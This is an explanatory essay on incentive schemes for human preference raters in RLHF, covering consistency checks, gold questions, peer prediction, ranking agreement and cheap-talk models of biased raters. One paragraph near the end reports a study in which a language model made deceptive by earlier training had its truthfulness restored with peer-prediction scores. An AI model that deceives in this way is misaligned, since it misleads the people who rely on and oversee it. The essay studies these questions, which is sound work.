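Suppose a careful rater contradicts herself on only 1% of pairs. Her labels will match 99% of the time if she judges every pair, and 89% of the time if she flips a coin on a fifth of them. This is a much wider gap than expert review produced. With 57 repeats, the developer could flag anyone with three or more contradictions. It would wrongly flag about 2% of fully careful raters and miss about 5% of those who flip a coin on a fifth of pairs. (The model treats a pair as careful or careless on both occasions. If the rater decided afresh each time, the match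 rate would drop to 81% and she would be easier to catch.)

The match rate also gives an estimate of q. If s is the match rate minus the contradiction rate for a fully careful rater, which is 0.98 here, then

estimated q = (2 × observed match rate − 1) / s

A rater whose labels match on 90% of repeats gets an estimate of 82%.

In simulations, self-consistency checks beat even the best possible expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion is most evenly divided. But Liu and colleagues did not ask real raters to label pairs twice. In their main pay calculations, they assumed that careful raters contradict themselves 1% of the time, and in sensitivity tests they tried rates up to 10%.

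Real people may be much less steady. In the small repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their answers on 32% of pairs. If those people were all paying attention, a fully careful rater would match herself 68% of the time, and one who flipped a coin on a fifth of pairs would do so 64% of the time. The developer would need about 1,900 repeats to tell them apart. (That test allowed ties, so a forced choice might give a different rate.)

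Whether repeats work better than expert review depends on why careful people disagree. If everyone wavers, with a 73% chance of choosing B each time, a careful rater will match herself 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as she would match a typical expert. Repeats then save the expert's wages but provide no extra information. If instead 73% of people consistently prefer B and the other 27% consistently prefer A, her labels will almost always match each other. The advantage of repeats therefore comes from persistent disagreement. Using the measure τ from Saravanan and colleagues, s is μ² for a typical expert and μ² + τ for repeats, so the difference is τ.

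### Consistent answers without judgement

A rater who always picks the longer reply will pass every self-consistency check. Her estimated q will be 100%, higher than that of a careful colleague who sometimes changes her mind about close pairs. A rater who always picks the reply with bullet points will pass too, and so may one who asks the same chatbot each time. Swapping the replies between left and right exposes raters who always press the same button, but it doesn't expose those who choose by length.

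Paying raters for consistency could make the problem worse. A rater who knows she loses money for contradicting herself has a reason to stop choosing at random, but she can get a perfect consistency score by always choosing the longer reply, which takes only a second. The coin-flip model can't represent this strategy.

Raters who all follow the same rule can overturn a majority preference, whereas random answers only shrink the majority. If 60% of careful raters prefer a concise reply to a padded one, the padded reply will still win if a fifth of all raters have learned to choose the longer reply every time.

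Expert review has a better chance of catching such a rule, particularly if the developer doesn't pick the pairs at random. An expert could select 20 pairs in which the longer reply is plainly worse. A rater who follows the rule would get all 20 wrong, even though repeated pairs would never expose her.

### Turning checks into pay

A developer that can measure care, even roughly, can pay for it. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. A bonus contract pays a base sum plus a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks. A linear contract pays a little more for every check passed.

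Suppose the developer uses 100 repeats, and a careful rater never contradicts herself. Under the bonus contract, she gets $50 if at least 90 repeats match. Under the linear contract, she gets $1 for each match above 50, the average number she would get by flipping a coin.

| Share of pairs judged carefully | Expected matches | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
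| 70% | 85 | 10% | $5 | $35 |
| 80% | 90 | 58% | $29 | $40 |
| 90% | 95 | 99% | $49 | $45 |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | $50 | $50 |

The bonus gives a rater a strong reason to go from 70% to 80%, since this raises her expected pay by $24. Going from 90% to 100% is worth less than a dollar, so she will probably stop somewhere above the pass mark. Linear pay would instead give her $5 more for each 10-point increase.

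To compare the contracts, Liu and colleagues start from an ideal in which the developer can observe q directly. It would then choose the level of care that maximizes its gain after paying the rater, and pay her just enough to accept the job. In reality, the developer sees only the results of n checks, which depend partly on luck. The model assumes raters dislike risk, so they want extra pay to make up for the chance that bad luck will reduce their earnings. The shortfall is how much worse off the developer is than in the ideal.

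As the number of checks grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

- 1/√(In log n) for the bonus contract
- 1/(In) for the linear contract

Here I is the Fisher information in one check, a standard measure of how precisely an observation can be used to estimate an unknown quantity. It is high when a small change in care changes the chance of passing by a lot relative to the effect of luck. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the shortfall to 10% of its earlier size under linear pay, but only to 26% under the bonus.

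The bonus does worse because the rater adjusts to it. More checks measure her care more accurately, so she can settle closer to the pass mark without much danger. She still runs some risk of narrowly missing it, and that risk falls slowly as checks are added. A bonus would work much better if she could choose only between a few fixed levels of care. Mira Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially. Raters can presumably be slightly more or less careful, so the slower rate seems more realistic here.

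Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/(In). This result limits only the rate, so a complicated contract might still leave a somewhat smaller shortfall than linear pay for a given number of checks.

For a check that a rater passes with probability (1 + sq)/2, the information is

I = s² / (1 − s²q²)

In one of their examples, the ideal level of care is 94%. For repeats with a 1% contradiction rate, s is 0.98 and I is about 6.6. For a typical expert and pairs that divide people 73 to 27, s is 0.21 and I is about 0.047, so linear pay would need about 140 times as many expert checks to keep the shortfall the same. With 100 checks and the example's other assumptions, the developer loses about 0.04% of its ideal gain with repeats and about 6% with the expert.

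These percentages depend on invented formulas for how raters value money and effort. But if the repeats measure care as well as the model assumes, even a simple contract comes very close to the ideal. A developer would then gain more from checking whether consistent raters are careful than from refining the contract.

In practice, a bonus is also easy to explain and sets a clear standard for raters to meet. It gives the developer more direct control than linear pay does over how much care raters take. If raters didn't mind risk at all, linear pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

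Developers don't know in advance how hard raters find the work or how much they value a bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest learning this by trying different bonuses and pass marks, then favouring the ones that have given the best value so far. In their model, the benefit goes to the developer, and under the best contract raters end up no better off than if they had refused the job.

### Gold questions

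A gold question is an item with a known answer that the developer mixes into the rater's work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for choosing them. The answer should be certain, because a careful rater could fail a question on which opinion is divided. The question should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only on the gold questions.

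The researchers use a reward model to find such questions in a preference dataset. The model estimates the probability that people prefer the first reply in each pair, and the developer keeps the pairs whose probabilities are furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any poorly chosen pairs. To test this, the researchers ran one reward model on six datasets and examined the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. On most of the datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of these pairs.

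They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. If there are only a few, raters can work together to identify them, as Alessandro Checco and colleagues described in 2018.

The researchers then compared two kinds of test question in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF and chose the safer reply in each. Two pairs were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying the question as an attention check and naming the reply to select.

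| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better. This makes sense, since a person can follow an instruction without comparing the replies. But the evidence for a difference is modest, because the two gaps differ by only four points and, with seven pairs per person, a single answer changes someone's accuracy by 14 points.

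Liu and colleagues also suggest that the gold questions had a stronger influence on how raters behaved. The gap between those who passed and those who failed can't show this, because it would also appear if the questions only identified people who were already careful. Testing for an influence would require comparing the average accuracy of all raters in each condition, ideally with a third group that had no test questions or bonus. Liu and colleagues do cite some earlier evidence that such bonuses work, a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate.

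Two gold questions are too few to assess an individual rater. In the coin-flip model, a rater who gets 81% of clear pairs right is judging about 62% of them and guessing the rest. She would still pass both questions about two times in three, and someone who guessed every time would pass both one time in four.

### Care on clear pairs and on contested ones

Gold questions test raters on pairs with clear answers, but developers also need careful labels on close pairs, which have no clear answer. A rater could read the first few lines of each reply, reject one if it is obviously bad, and guess otherwise. She might pass every gold question, and the developer would then trust all her labels, even though those on close pairs carried no information.

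The Prolific experiment doesn't test for this. The researchers needed fairly clear answers to measure accuracy, so they chose the other seven pairs from those where a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. The results therefore show that performance on very clear pairs goes with performance on other clear pairs, but not whether it predicts care on contested ones.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* has the same limitation. It concerns subjective labelling, but its four test questions come from examples on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly. In one, a speaker says that $100 for getting vaccinated came in handy, and the matching label is "Support Incentives". A worker who gets this right has probably read the quote, but may still be careless with quotes that need more thought.

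Gold questions chosen because a reward model is certain of the answer are pairs that existing models already handle well, so a rater who gives them to a chatbot will probably get them right. These are also the pairs for which the developer least needs human labels.

But a question can have a certain answer without being easy. A developer could take an accurate tenancy summary, change the notice period in the last paragraph, and ask which version is better. Only a rater who reads to the end and compares the details will reliably answer correctly. In 2011, David Oleson and colleagues proposed producing gold questions at scale by altering existing data, with people checking which alterations to use. Unlike the most obvious pairs, questions like these can test whether raters look for hidden errors.

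Developers can combine such questions with repeats of contested pairs, to catch a rater who would read carefully when an error is likely but answer at random when the choice is a matter of taste. They can also give raters a reason to admit uncertainty. In 2016, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a payment rule that uses gold questions to encourage workers to skip any question they aren't confident about. A forced choice makes even a careful rater guess when she can't tell which response is better.

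With the goldfish poems, the developer has no error to plant, and repeating the comparison can show only whether a rater chooses the same poem twice. To learn more about whether she read them, the developer could compare her answers with those of other raters.

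## Paying raters by comparison with other raters

The simplest scheme gives two raters the same pair of outputs and pays them if their labels match. Raters who read the outputs carefully should agree more often than raters who label at random, so a match suggests care. But the scheme pays each rater to predict the other's label, and her best prediction may differ from her own judgement.

Suppose every pair compares an output from a developer's current model (A) with one from an experimental model (B), and raters know from experience that only 20% of honest judgements favour B. One rater prefers B in a particular pair. Her reaction is some evidence that this B is unusually good, so she now thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague would prefer it too. If a match pays $1, she expects 30 cents for reporting B and 70 cents for reporting A, so she reports A. Raters who prefer A also report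 A, so the developer sees a unanimous preference for A even on pairs where the experimental model did well.

The remedy is to subtract the base rate, which is how often colleagues give the same answer on other pairs.

| Her judgement | Her report | Chance of a match | Base rate | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 30% | 20% | +$0.10 |
| B | A | 70% | 80% | −$0.10 |
| A | A | 82.5% | 80% | +$0.025 |
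| A | B | 17.5% | 20% | −$0.025 |

(Two raters both prefer B in 6% of cases and disagree in 28%, so both prefer A in the other 66%, and 66 / 80 is 82.5%.) Honest reports now earn money on average, and false ones lose it.

Economists use the term "peer prediction" for rules that score a person's report against other people's reports. Most of these rules are designed to produce a truthful equilibrium, in which honest reporting is each rater's best choice if the others report honestly. The calculations in the table depend on the other raters' honesty, because they treat colleagues' labels as their real judgements.

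### What the main designs ask of raters

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser gave peer prediction its name in 2005. Under their rule, a rater reports only her label. The developer works out what someone with that judgement should expect a colleague to report, and pays the rater according to the accuracy of this forecast. In the example, a report of B gives a 30% forecast that the colleague will choose B, and a report of A gives a 17.5% forecast. The payment is a proper scoring rule, so the forecast she believes earns her the most on average. If the payment is $1 minus the squared error, a rater who prefers B expects 79.0 cents if she reports B and 77.4 cents if she reports A.

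To make the forecasts, the developer has to know how each judgement changes a rater's beliefs. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, call it extremely unrealistic to expect such detailed knowledge.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, avoids this problem by asking raters for the forecasts. Each rater gives her own label and predicts what share of the others will choose each label. She earns more if her label is more common than people predicted, and also if her own prediction was accurate. Suppose 30% of raters choose B on one pair. Those who prefer B predict that 30% will choose it, the rest predict 17.5%, and the average prediction is 21%. B is more common than predicted, so choosing it earns a bonus, while choosing A incurs a penalty. Raters earn more by being honest because people who hold a view tend to expect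 it to be more widespread than others do. A rater who prefers B therefore expects it to be more common than her colleagues predicted.

The truth serum takes more of a rater's time because she has to answer two questions per pair. Its guarantee also requires an infinite number of raters, as Gao and colleagues point out. Later versions work with small groups but still require raters to make predictions.

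In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to estimate the base rate from the labels themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben both label one pair, and Ben also labels another pair that Ana hasn't seen. Ana gains $1 if her label matches Ben's on the shared pair, and loses $1 if that same label matches his label on the other pair. On average, the penalty has the same effect as subtracting the base rate. Raters don't have to make forecasts, and the developer doesn't need to know what they believe.

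Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended this approach in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. As Gao and colleagues summarize the rule, Ana earns the match minus the agreement expected by chance, given how often she and Ben use each answer on other pairs. This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, used as a payment. In the opening example, honest raters match 72% of the time and chance agreement is 68%, so they earn 4 cents per label on average. A rater who always reports A matches 80% of the time, but her chance agreement is also 80%, so she earns nothing.

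| Design | What each rater reports | What it assumes about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | A label | Raters share the same beliefs before reading, and the developer knows them |
| Prelec | A label and a prediction of others' labels | Raters share the same beliefs before reading, and there are very many raters |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Labels on several pairs | The pairs look alike in advance, and a rater's own judgement makes her expect more agreement than usual |
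| Shnayder and colleagues | Labels on several items, with any number of answers | The items look alike in advance, and each judgement makes the same answer more likely and every other answer less likely |

### Payments for comparisons that share an output

A developer often compares the same output with several others, so the labels are not independent. If A beat B and B beat C, A will probably beat C. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule doesn't account for this, because it treats each pair as a separate draw from the same source.

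Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on this link. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, and no two raters need to judge the same pair. Suppose there are three poems about goldfish, A, B and C. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. The developer pays Ana $2 if her label matches the order that Ben's and Cleo's labels imply, and charges her $2 if it contradicts that order.

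| Ben chooses | Cleo chooses | Implied order of A and B | Ana's pay if she chooses A | Ana's pay if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | A above B | +$2 | −$2 |
| B over C | C over A | B above A | −$2 | +$2 |
| C over B | C over A | None | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | None | 0 | 0 |

Ana doesn't know what the others chose, but if she prefers A, she should think that A is probably the better poem, and so that C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Under the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, raters choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 27% of the time, so choosing A earns Ana an average of 92 cents. If C is one point above A or one point below B, she averages 44 cents. Choosing B would lose her the same amount in each case.

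The argument requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. Before they read the outputs, raters must also have no reason to expect one to beat another.

On these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that there is a truthful equilibrium, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, which pays the same. A few questions with known answers would reveal that strategy. If everyone ignores the poems and chooses by coin flip, average pay is zero.

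They also prove that no essentially different payment based on three labels would work in every situation where this one does. The developer can rescale the payments or add an amount that Ana's label doesn't affect, such as $2 per pair so that nobody ever owes money. To make sure suitable third outputs exist, the developer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons as planned.

The transitivity condition can fail even when most raters order every pair correctly. In one of their examples, raters put neighbouring items in the right order 90% of the time but the best and worst items in the right order only 60% of the time. An honest rater then loses 21 cents per comparison on average. Uneven attention can have the same effect. In Xing's example of three answers, 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C. A is better than B, but its merit is hard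 for most raters to see. A rater who noticed it and knew these percentages would expect to lose 56 cents by choosing A over B and gain 56 cents by choosing B.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, worked out the three comparisons from the rankings, and calculated what the rule would have paid. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the payments. In their main test, on 249 women from a similar background, 76% of participants had a positive average, compared with about half when all the answers were replaced with coin flips. In the full dataset, the share was 79%.

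Majorities were consistent for every set of three sushi in the main group, but only 69% of the sets satisfied the strong condition. So the rule can still favour honest reports when its assumptions hold only roughly. The test doesn't show that the payments would have made anyone more honest, because the participants had already given their rankings for other reasons.

### Paying for agreement between rankings

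Paying for a match failed in the opening example because raters knew that the experimental model usually lost. If the developer removed every clue to which model wrote which output, raters would start with no expectation either way. A rater who preferred B would then think that a colleague was more likely than not to agree, so a simple match payment would reward her for reporting her preference.

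Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. A rater earns a point for each pair of outputs that she and a colleague rank in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they rank in opposite orders. If Ana ranks four poems A, B, C, D and Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Ana scores 4. This score is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. If each rater compares only two outputs, the rule is the same as paying for a match.

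The rule assumes that the outputs have a true order, that before reading the outputs raters don't expect any one to do better than the others, and that their impressions are more likely to put two outputs in the right order than the wrong one. This last condition must hold whatever a rater thinks of the other outputs. Raters can differ in accuracy and can have detailed opinions that a ranking leaves out. Allowing for such opinions is an advantage over rules that only work if raters report everything they know.

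Chen and colleagues prove that, if the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of pay. Honesty is therefore her best choice even if she dislikes risk or only cares about reaching the score she needs to keep her job. The proof starts with a false ranking and swaps neighbouring items one pair at a time until the ranking matches her judgement. Each swap corrects only one comparison and makes it more likely to match the other raters' reports, which improves her chances of higher pay.

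Because the rule doesn't subtract a base rate, raters can get the maximum score without reading anything if they all submit the same ranking, for example by agreeing to rank the poems in the order they appear on the screen. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues shuffle and reword the outputs separately for each rater, so that such a plan no longer produces agreement. They prove that when raters can't coordinate on labels such as "first", honest reporting pays better than any other combination of strategies except everyone reversing their rankings.

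In simulations that met the assumptions, honest reporting gave the better distribution of pay at every level. With groups of 25 people from the sushi dataset, it usually did better than random reporting, but not at every level of pay. The researchers also repeatedly swapped neighbouring items in one person's ranking, and her average score fell as the number of swaps rose.

This rule needs at least two raters to judge the same pair of outputs, whereas the rule in *Carrot and Stick* also works with one label per pair.

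Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a third rule for comparisons, Acyclic Peer Agreement, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. Their abstract says only that they "hope to prove" that the rule has three properties: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. Judging by the names, these mean that raters shouldn't be able to settle into answering without reading, that honesty should be a rater's best response when the others are honest, and that the rule should reward effort.

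| Property | *Carrot and Stick* | Ordinal agreement | Acyclic Peer Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best response to honest colleagues | Proved | Proved, whatever the rater's attitude to risk | Hoped for |
| Answering without reading pays less | Proved if all raters use the same strategy | Proved if raters can't coordinate on labels | Hoped for |
| The rule rewards costly effort | Not in the model | Not proved, though pay falls with accuracy in simulations | Hoped for |

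The proofs for *Carrot and Stick* also assume that raters care only about their pay, and not about what the model learns.

### Agreement on a cheap cue

Peer prediction always allows equilibria in which nobody reports a real judgement. If all of Ana's colleagues ignore the poems, reading them won't help her match anyone. The rules that subtract a base rate were meant to make these equilibria unattractive, and they do stop raters from earning anything by always giving the same answer.

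But raters can see more than one thing about an output. Gao and colleagues give the example of students grading each other's essays, who can see the length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. If they all grade by length, their marks will agree on each essay, just as they would if they graded honestly.

Raters labelling preferences can earn more by all choosing the longer output than by reading both. Suppose the developer shuffles the outputs between left and right, so the base rate for each side is 50%, and careful raters agree with each other 73% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with $1 stakes, careful raters earn an average of 23 cents per pair. Raters who all choose the longer output always agree, so they earn an average of 50 cents per pair, and they can finish each pair in seconds.

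Raters can end up judging by length without conspiring. If length is unrelated to quality, raters earn money only from comparisons with colleagues who judge the same way, whether by length or by careful reading. Once about 32% of a careful rater's colleagues judge by length, she'll earn more by joining them, even if reading takes her no effort.

The rules for comparisons have the same weakness. Ranking by length always puts three outputs in a consistent order, so the payment in *Carrot and Stick* would give raters who go by length an average of 67 cents, compared with 14 cents for the sushi rankings. Ordinal agreement would give these raters the maximum score. Shuffling the outputs doesn't hide their length, and rewriting them to the same length would change what raters are judging. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ordinal rule would work less well when raters share a cue like this.

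Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule that uses only raters' reports and works without advance knowledge of how judgements are distributed. If glancing and careful reading produce the same pattern of reports, such a rule pays the same for both, and raters are better off glancing because it takes less effort. The theorem shows that this situation can occur under every such rule, but not that it always does. If no cue produced as much agreement as careful reading, honesty could still pay best.

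This weakness is serious for preference labels because real raters see length and layout immediately and already respond to them. Paying raters by comparison with their colleagues may reward a rater who always chooses the longer output, just as paying for consistency would.

### When trusted checks do better

One way to keep raters from relying on a shared shortcut is to have a trusted expert judge some of the pairs. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying raters with such checks. The simpler one pays raters for agreeing with the expert on checked pairs and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The other uses peer prediction to set the pay for unchecked pairs.

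They prove that, under fairly natural conditions, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than peer prediction does, for all the rules they reviewed. It also gives a stronger guarantee, which is that careful, honest work is each rater's best choice whatever her colleagues do. They had expected peer prediction to need fewer checks because it uses extra information.

A worked example shows why. Suppose reading a pair properly costs a rater 90 cents' worth of time, and she agrees with the expert 73% of the time if she reads and 50% if she goes by length. The developer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment with $20 stakes, so reading earns her an average of $4.60 on a checked pair and going by length earns nothing. With fixed pay for unchecked pairs, the developer has to check p of them, where

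p × $4.60 = $0.90

which gives about 20%. Now suppose that raters also earn $20 stakes for matching each other on unchecked pairs. If they all go by length, each earns an average of $10 on those pairs. If they all read, they earn $3.70 per pair after the cost of their time. Reading doesn't become the better-paid equilibrium until the developer checks 63% of pairs. Matching payments give raters a reason to keep using the shortcut, and the checks have to outweigh it.

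The comparison counts only the number of checks, not the cost of the rewards. Gao and colleagues assumed that rewards cost nothing because they had course grades and virtual points in mind. The result also depends on having an expert whose answer is better evidence of what the developer wants than a rater's. That is reasonable for medication doses and tenancy summaries, but for the goldfish poems the expert may have different taste.

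Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another design in 2015, which arranges raters in layers. Experts check the top layer, and peer prediction sets the pay of raters in each lower layer by comparing their reports with those from the layer above. If raters in the top layer have a strong enough incentive to be honest, the only equilibrium is for raters in every layer to be honest. Each rater has to know which layer she is in.

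### Raters with different tastes

Even if nobody takes a shortcut, peer prediction can penalise a sincere minority. Suppose four fifths of raters like couplets and rank the poems A, C, B, while a fifth prefer jokes and rank them B, C, A. Ana, who prefers jokes, has to compare A with B. Under the rule in *Carrot and Stick*, she loses an average of $1.20 if she honestly reports B and gains $1.20 if she reports A. She might answer honestly at first if she thinks her taste is typical, but she will soon learn from her pay that it isn't.

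Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions can fail when preferences are polarised, but consider them reasonable for judgements of language-model outputs because people broadly agree about those. That seems optimistic, given how often Zhang and colleagues found raters preferring opposite replies. A payment that makes the minority conform would remove the disagreement that a developer needs if it wants to serve different users.

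A developer might instead compare each rater with people like her. *Carrot and Stick* does this for social networks with a rule that pays people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with a stranger. The researchers tried it on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, counting whether a user listened to an artist as that user's report. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount, and the average was 0.37 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the Beatles the average was 0.14, perhaps because their listeners were less often friends with each other.

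A site like Last.fm already has a record of who is friends with whom, but a developer would have to work out which raters have similar tastes. If the developer used their labels to do this, a rater could influence which colleagues she was compared with. Groups based on age or country would be harder to manipulate, but they may not predict very well whether someone likes rhyming couplets.

### Small rewards and noisy pay

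The reward for honesty can also be small compared with the variation due to chance. In the sushi data, honest answers earned an average of 14 cents per comparison, while each comparison paid $2, nothing or −$2. If every rater earned that average and the comparisons were independent, an honest rater would need about 270 comparisons to have a 95% chance of earning more than zero. In the test itself, nearly a quarter of the main group had average pay of zero or less over 100 comparisons.

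A rater also has to be paid for the time she spends reading. If careful work takes four and a half minutes longer than a guess, and her time is worth $12 an hour, reading must earn her 90 cents more per pair than guessing. At the level of agreement in the sushi data, the developer would have to raise the stakes from $2 to about $13. Few people would accept a job that might charge them $13 for an honest opinion, so the developer would have to add a fixed sum to every payment.

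Chen and colleagues suggest scoring each label against many pairs of other raters and paying the average, which reduces the role of luck without weakening the incentive to be honest. This requires more labels on related comparisons. A rater whose taste differs from the majority's would still lose money on average, however many other raters the developer used.

### Evidence from people

Experiments with real payments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies, from 2011, 2012 and 2014, in which participants reported truthfully. In another 2014 study, participants colluded on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues also report that spot checks without peer prediction worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

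*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) shows how people respond when a survey asks them to predict other people's answers. Its dataset contains 12,384 responses from 1,152 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. In most versions of the task, they also predicted how others would answer. They earned 50 cents for completing the task and another 50 cents for correctly recalling one of their own answers, so the study didn't test whether a truth serum makes people honest.

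It did test whether predictions help find the right answer. The method looks for answers that are more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of raters choose the tenancy summary with the wrong notice period and 40% notice the mistake. Those who miss it expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who notice it realise it's easy to miss, so they expect 70% to choose the faulty summary. On average, raters predict 82% support for that summary, but it gets only 60%. The correct summary gets 40% against a prediction of 18%, so the method selects it even though it lost the vote.

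In *SP-Rank*, this approach recovered the true rankings better than ordinary voting rules. When workers ranked four items and predicted how others would rank them, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.13 to 0.54 under one voting rule and from 0.40 to 0.62 under another. This suggests that predictions could help a developer find differences that most raters overlook, which labels alone can't do. But the questions in *SP-Rank* had correct answers. If a minority simply prefers jokes, its members may also know they are a minority, and a surprisingly popular answer would then be no evidence of which poem is better.

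Researchers have also used peer prediction to train language models, with models taking the place of raters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. The result doesn't show how people would respond to similar payments, because the scores changed the model through training rather than by giving a worker a reason to read more carefully.

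Both *Carrot and Stick* and *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* mention RLHF as a possible use, but neither names a developer that pays its raters this way. Developers disclose little about how they buy preference labels, so some could be paying raters this way without outsiders knowing.

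## When a rater with something at stake can be believed

Payment rules like these are designed for raters who care only about their pay, but some raters also care about what the model learns. In the example of the hiker who asked for a winter route, output A recommends hiring a guide, and output B gives the route with warnings. A rater who finds language models too cautious might choose B even when she thinks A is slightly better, because she wants future models to be less cautious. The developer can't check which output she thought was better, and she can misreport her judgement without penalty.

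Economists call a message like this cheap talk. The listener can't verify it, and it affects the sender only through what the listener does next. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, describes two extremes. The sender can reveal everything she knows if she and the listener want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing useful from her messages if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The same is true of a rater who wants the developer to think as highly of B as possible, whatever its merits, because she would send whichever label helped B most. The timid-model critic is between these extremes, because she wants bolder models but not ones whose advice endangers hikers.

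### How much bias a label can survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of such partial conflicts. Applied to a preference label, the model represents B's merit relative to A as a number from 0 (A is far better) to 1 (B is far better), with 0.5 for a tie. The rater knows this number. The developer considers every value equally likely until it sees her label, then estimates the number and loses the square of its error. The rater wants the estimate to exceed the true number by an amount b, her bias, and she loses the square of the estimate's distance from that target.

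Suppose b is 0.1 and the developer expects honest labels. It will then estimate 0.25 when it sees A and 0.75 when it sees B. A rater who puts B's merit at 0.45 wants an estimate of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so she chooses B although she thinks A is better. A developer that anticipates this will lower both estimates, which gives her a reason to choose B on still more pairs. The process stops at a cutoff where the rater is indifferent between the two labels, because her target is exactly halfway between the two estimates:

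cutoff + b = (estimate after A + estimate after B) / 2

If raters choose A below the cutoff c and B above it, the estimates are c/2 and (1 + c)/2. Solving the equation gives

c = 1/2 − 2b

At b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3 and the estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. The rater now chooses B on 70% of pairs, and in two sevenths of those cases she thinks A is better. Her labels are still useful. The developer's expected squared error is 0.083 with no label, 0.031 with her label and 0.021 with an honest label, so her label provides about 84% of the improvement an honest one would.

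The rater gains nothing from exaggerating, since the developer adjusts for it and its estimates are right on average. She would be better off if she could commit to being honest, but she has no way to do so. Once the developer trusted her, she would want to exaggerate again.

When b reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and she chooses B every time, so the developer learns nothing from the label. To see why, suppose she chose A only when B was almost worthless. The developer's estimate would then be about 0 after A and 0.5 after B. A rater who sees no merit in B but wants an estimate of 0.3 would still choose B, because 0.5 is closer to 0.3 than 0 is.

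### Finer scales and meaningless labels

A scale with more points might seem to let a biased rater say more. Crawford and Sobel proved that it helps only up to a limit. However many messages are available, she reveals only which of a few intervals contains the merit, and in the example each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof and confirmed the theorem.)

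There can be N intervals only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The eight points on a scale like Anthropic's early one can all have different meanings only if b is below about 0.009. At b = 0.04 the limit is four intervals. Once b reaches 1/12 the limit is at most two, so at b = 0.1 an eight-point scale can convey no more than a choice between two buttons. The most detail is lost at the top of the scale. At b = 0.04 the lowest interval covers merits from 0 to 0.01 and the highest covers everything from 0.51 up, so "B is slightly better" and "B is far better" would mean the same thing.

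Even if the rater's bias is small, the labels might be worthless. If the developer ignores them, the rater has no reason to make them depend on her judgement, and if they don't depend on it, the developer is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

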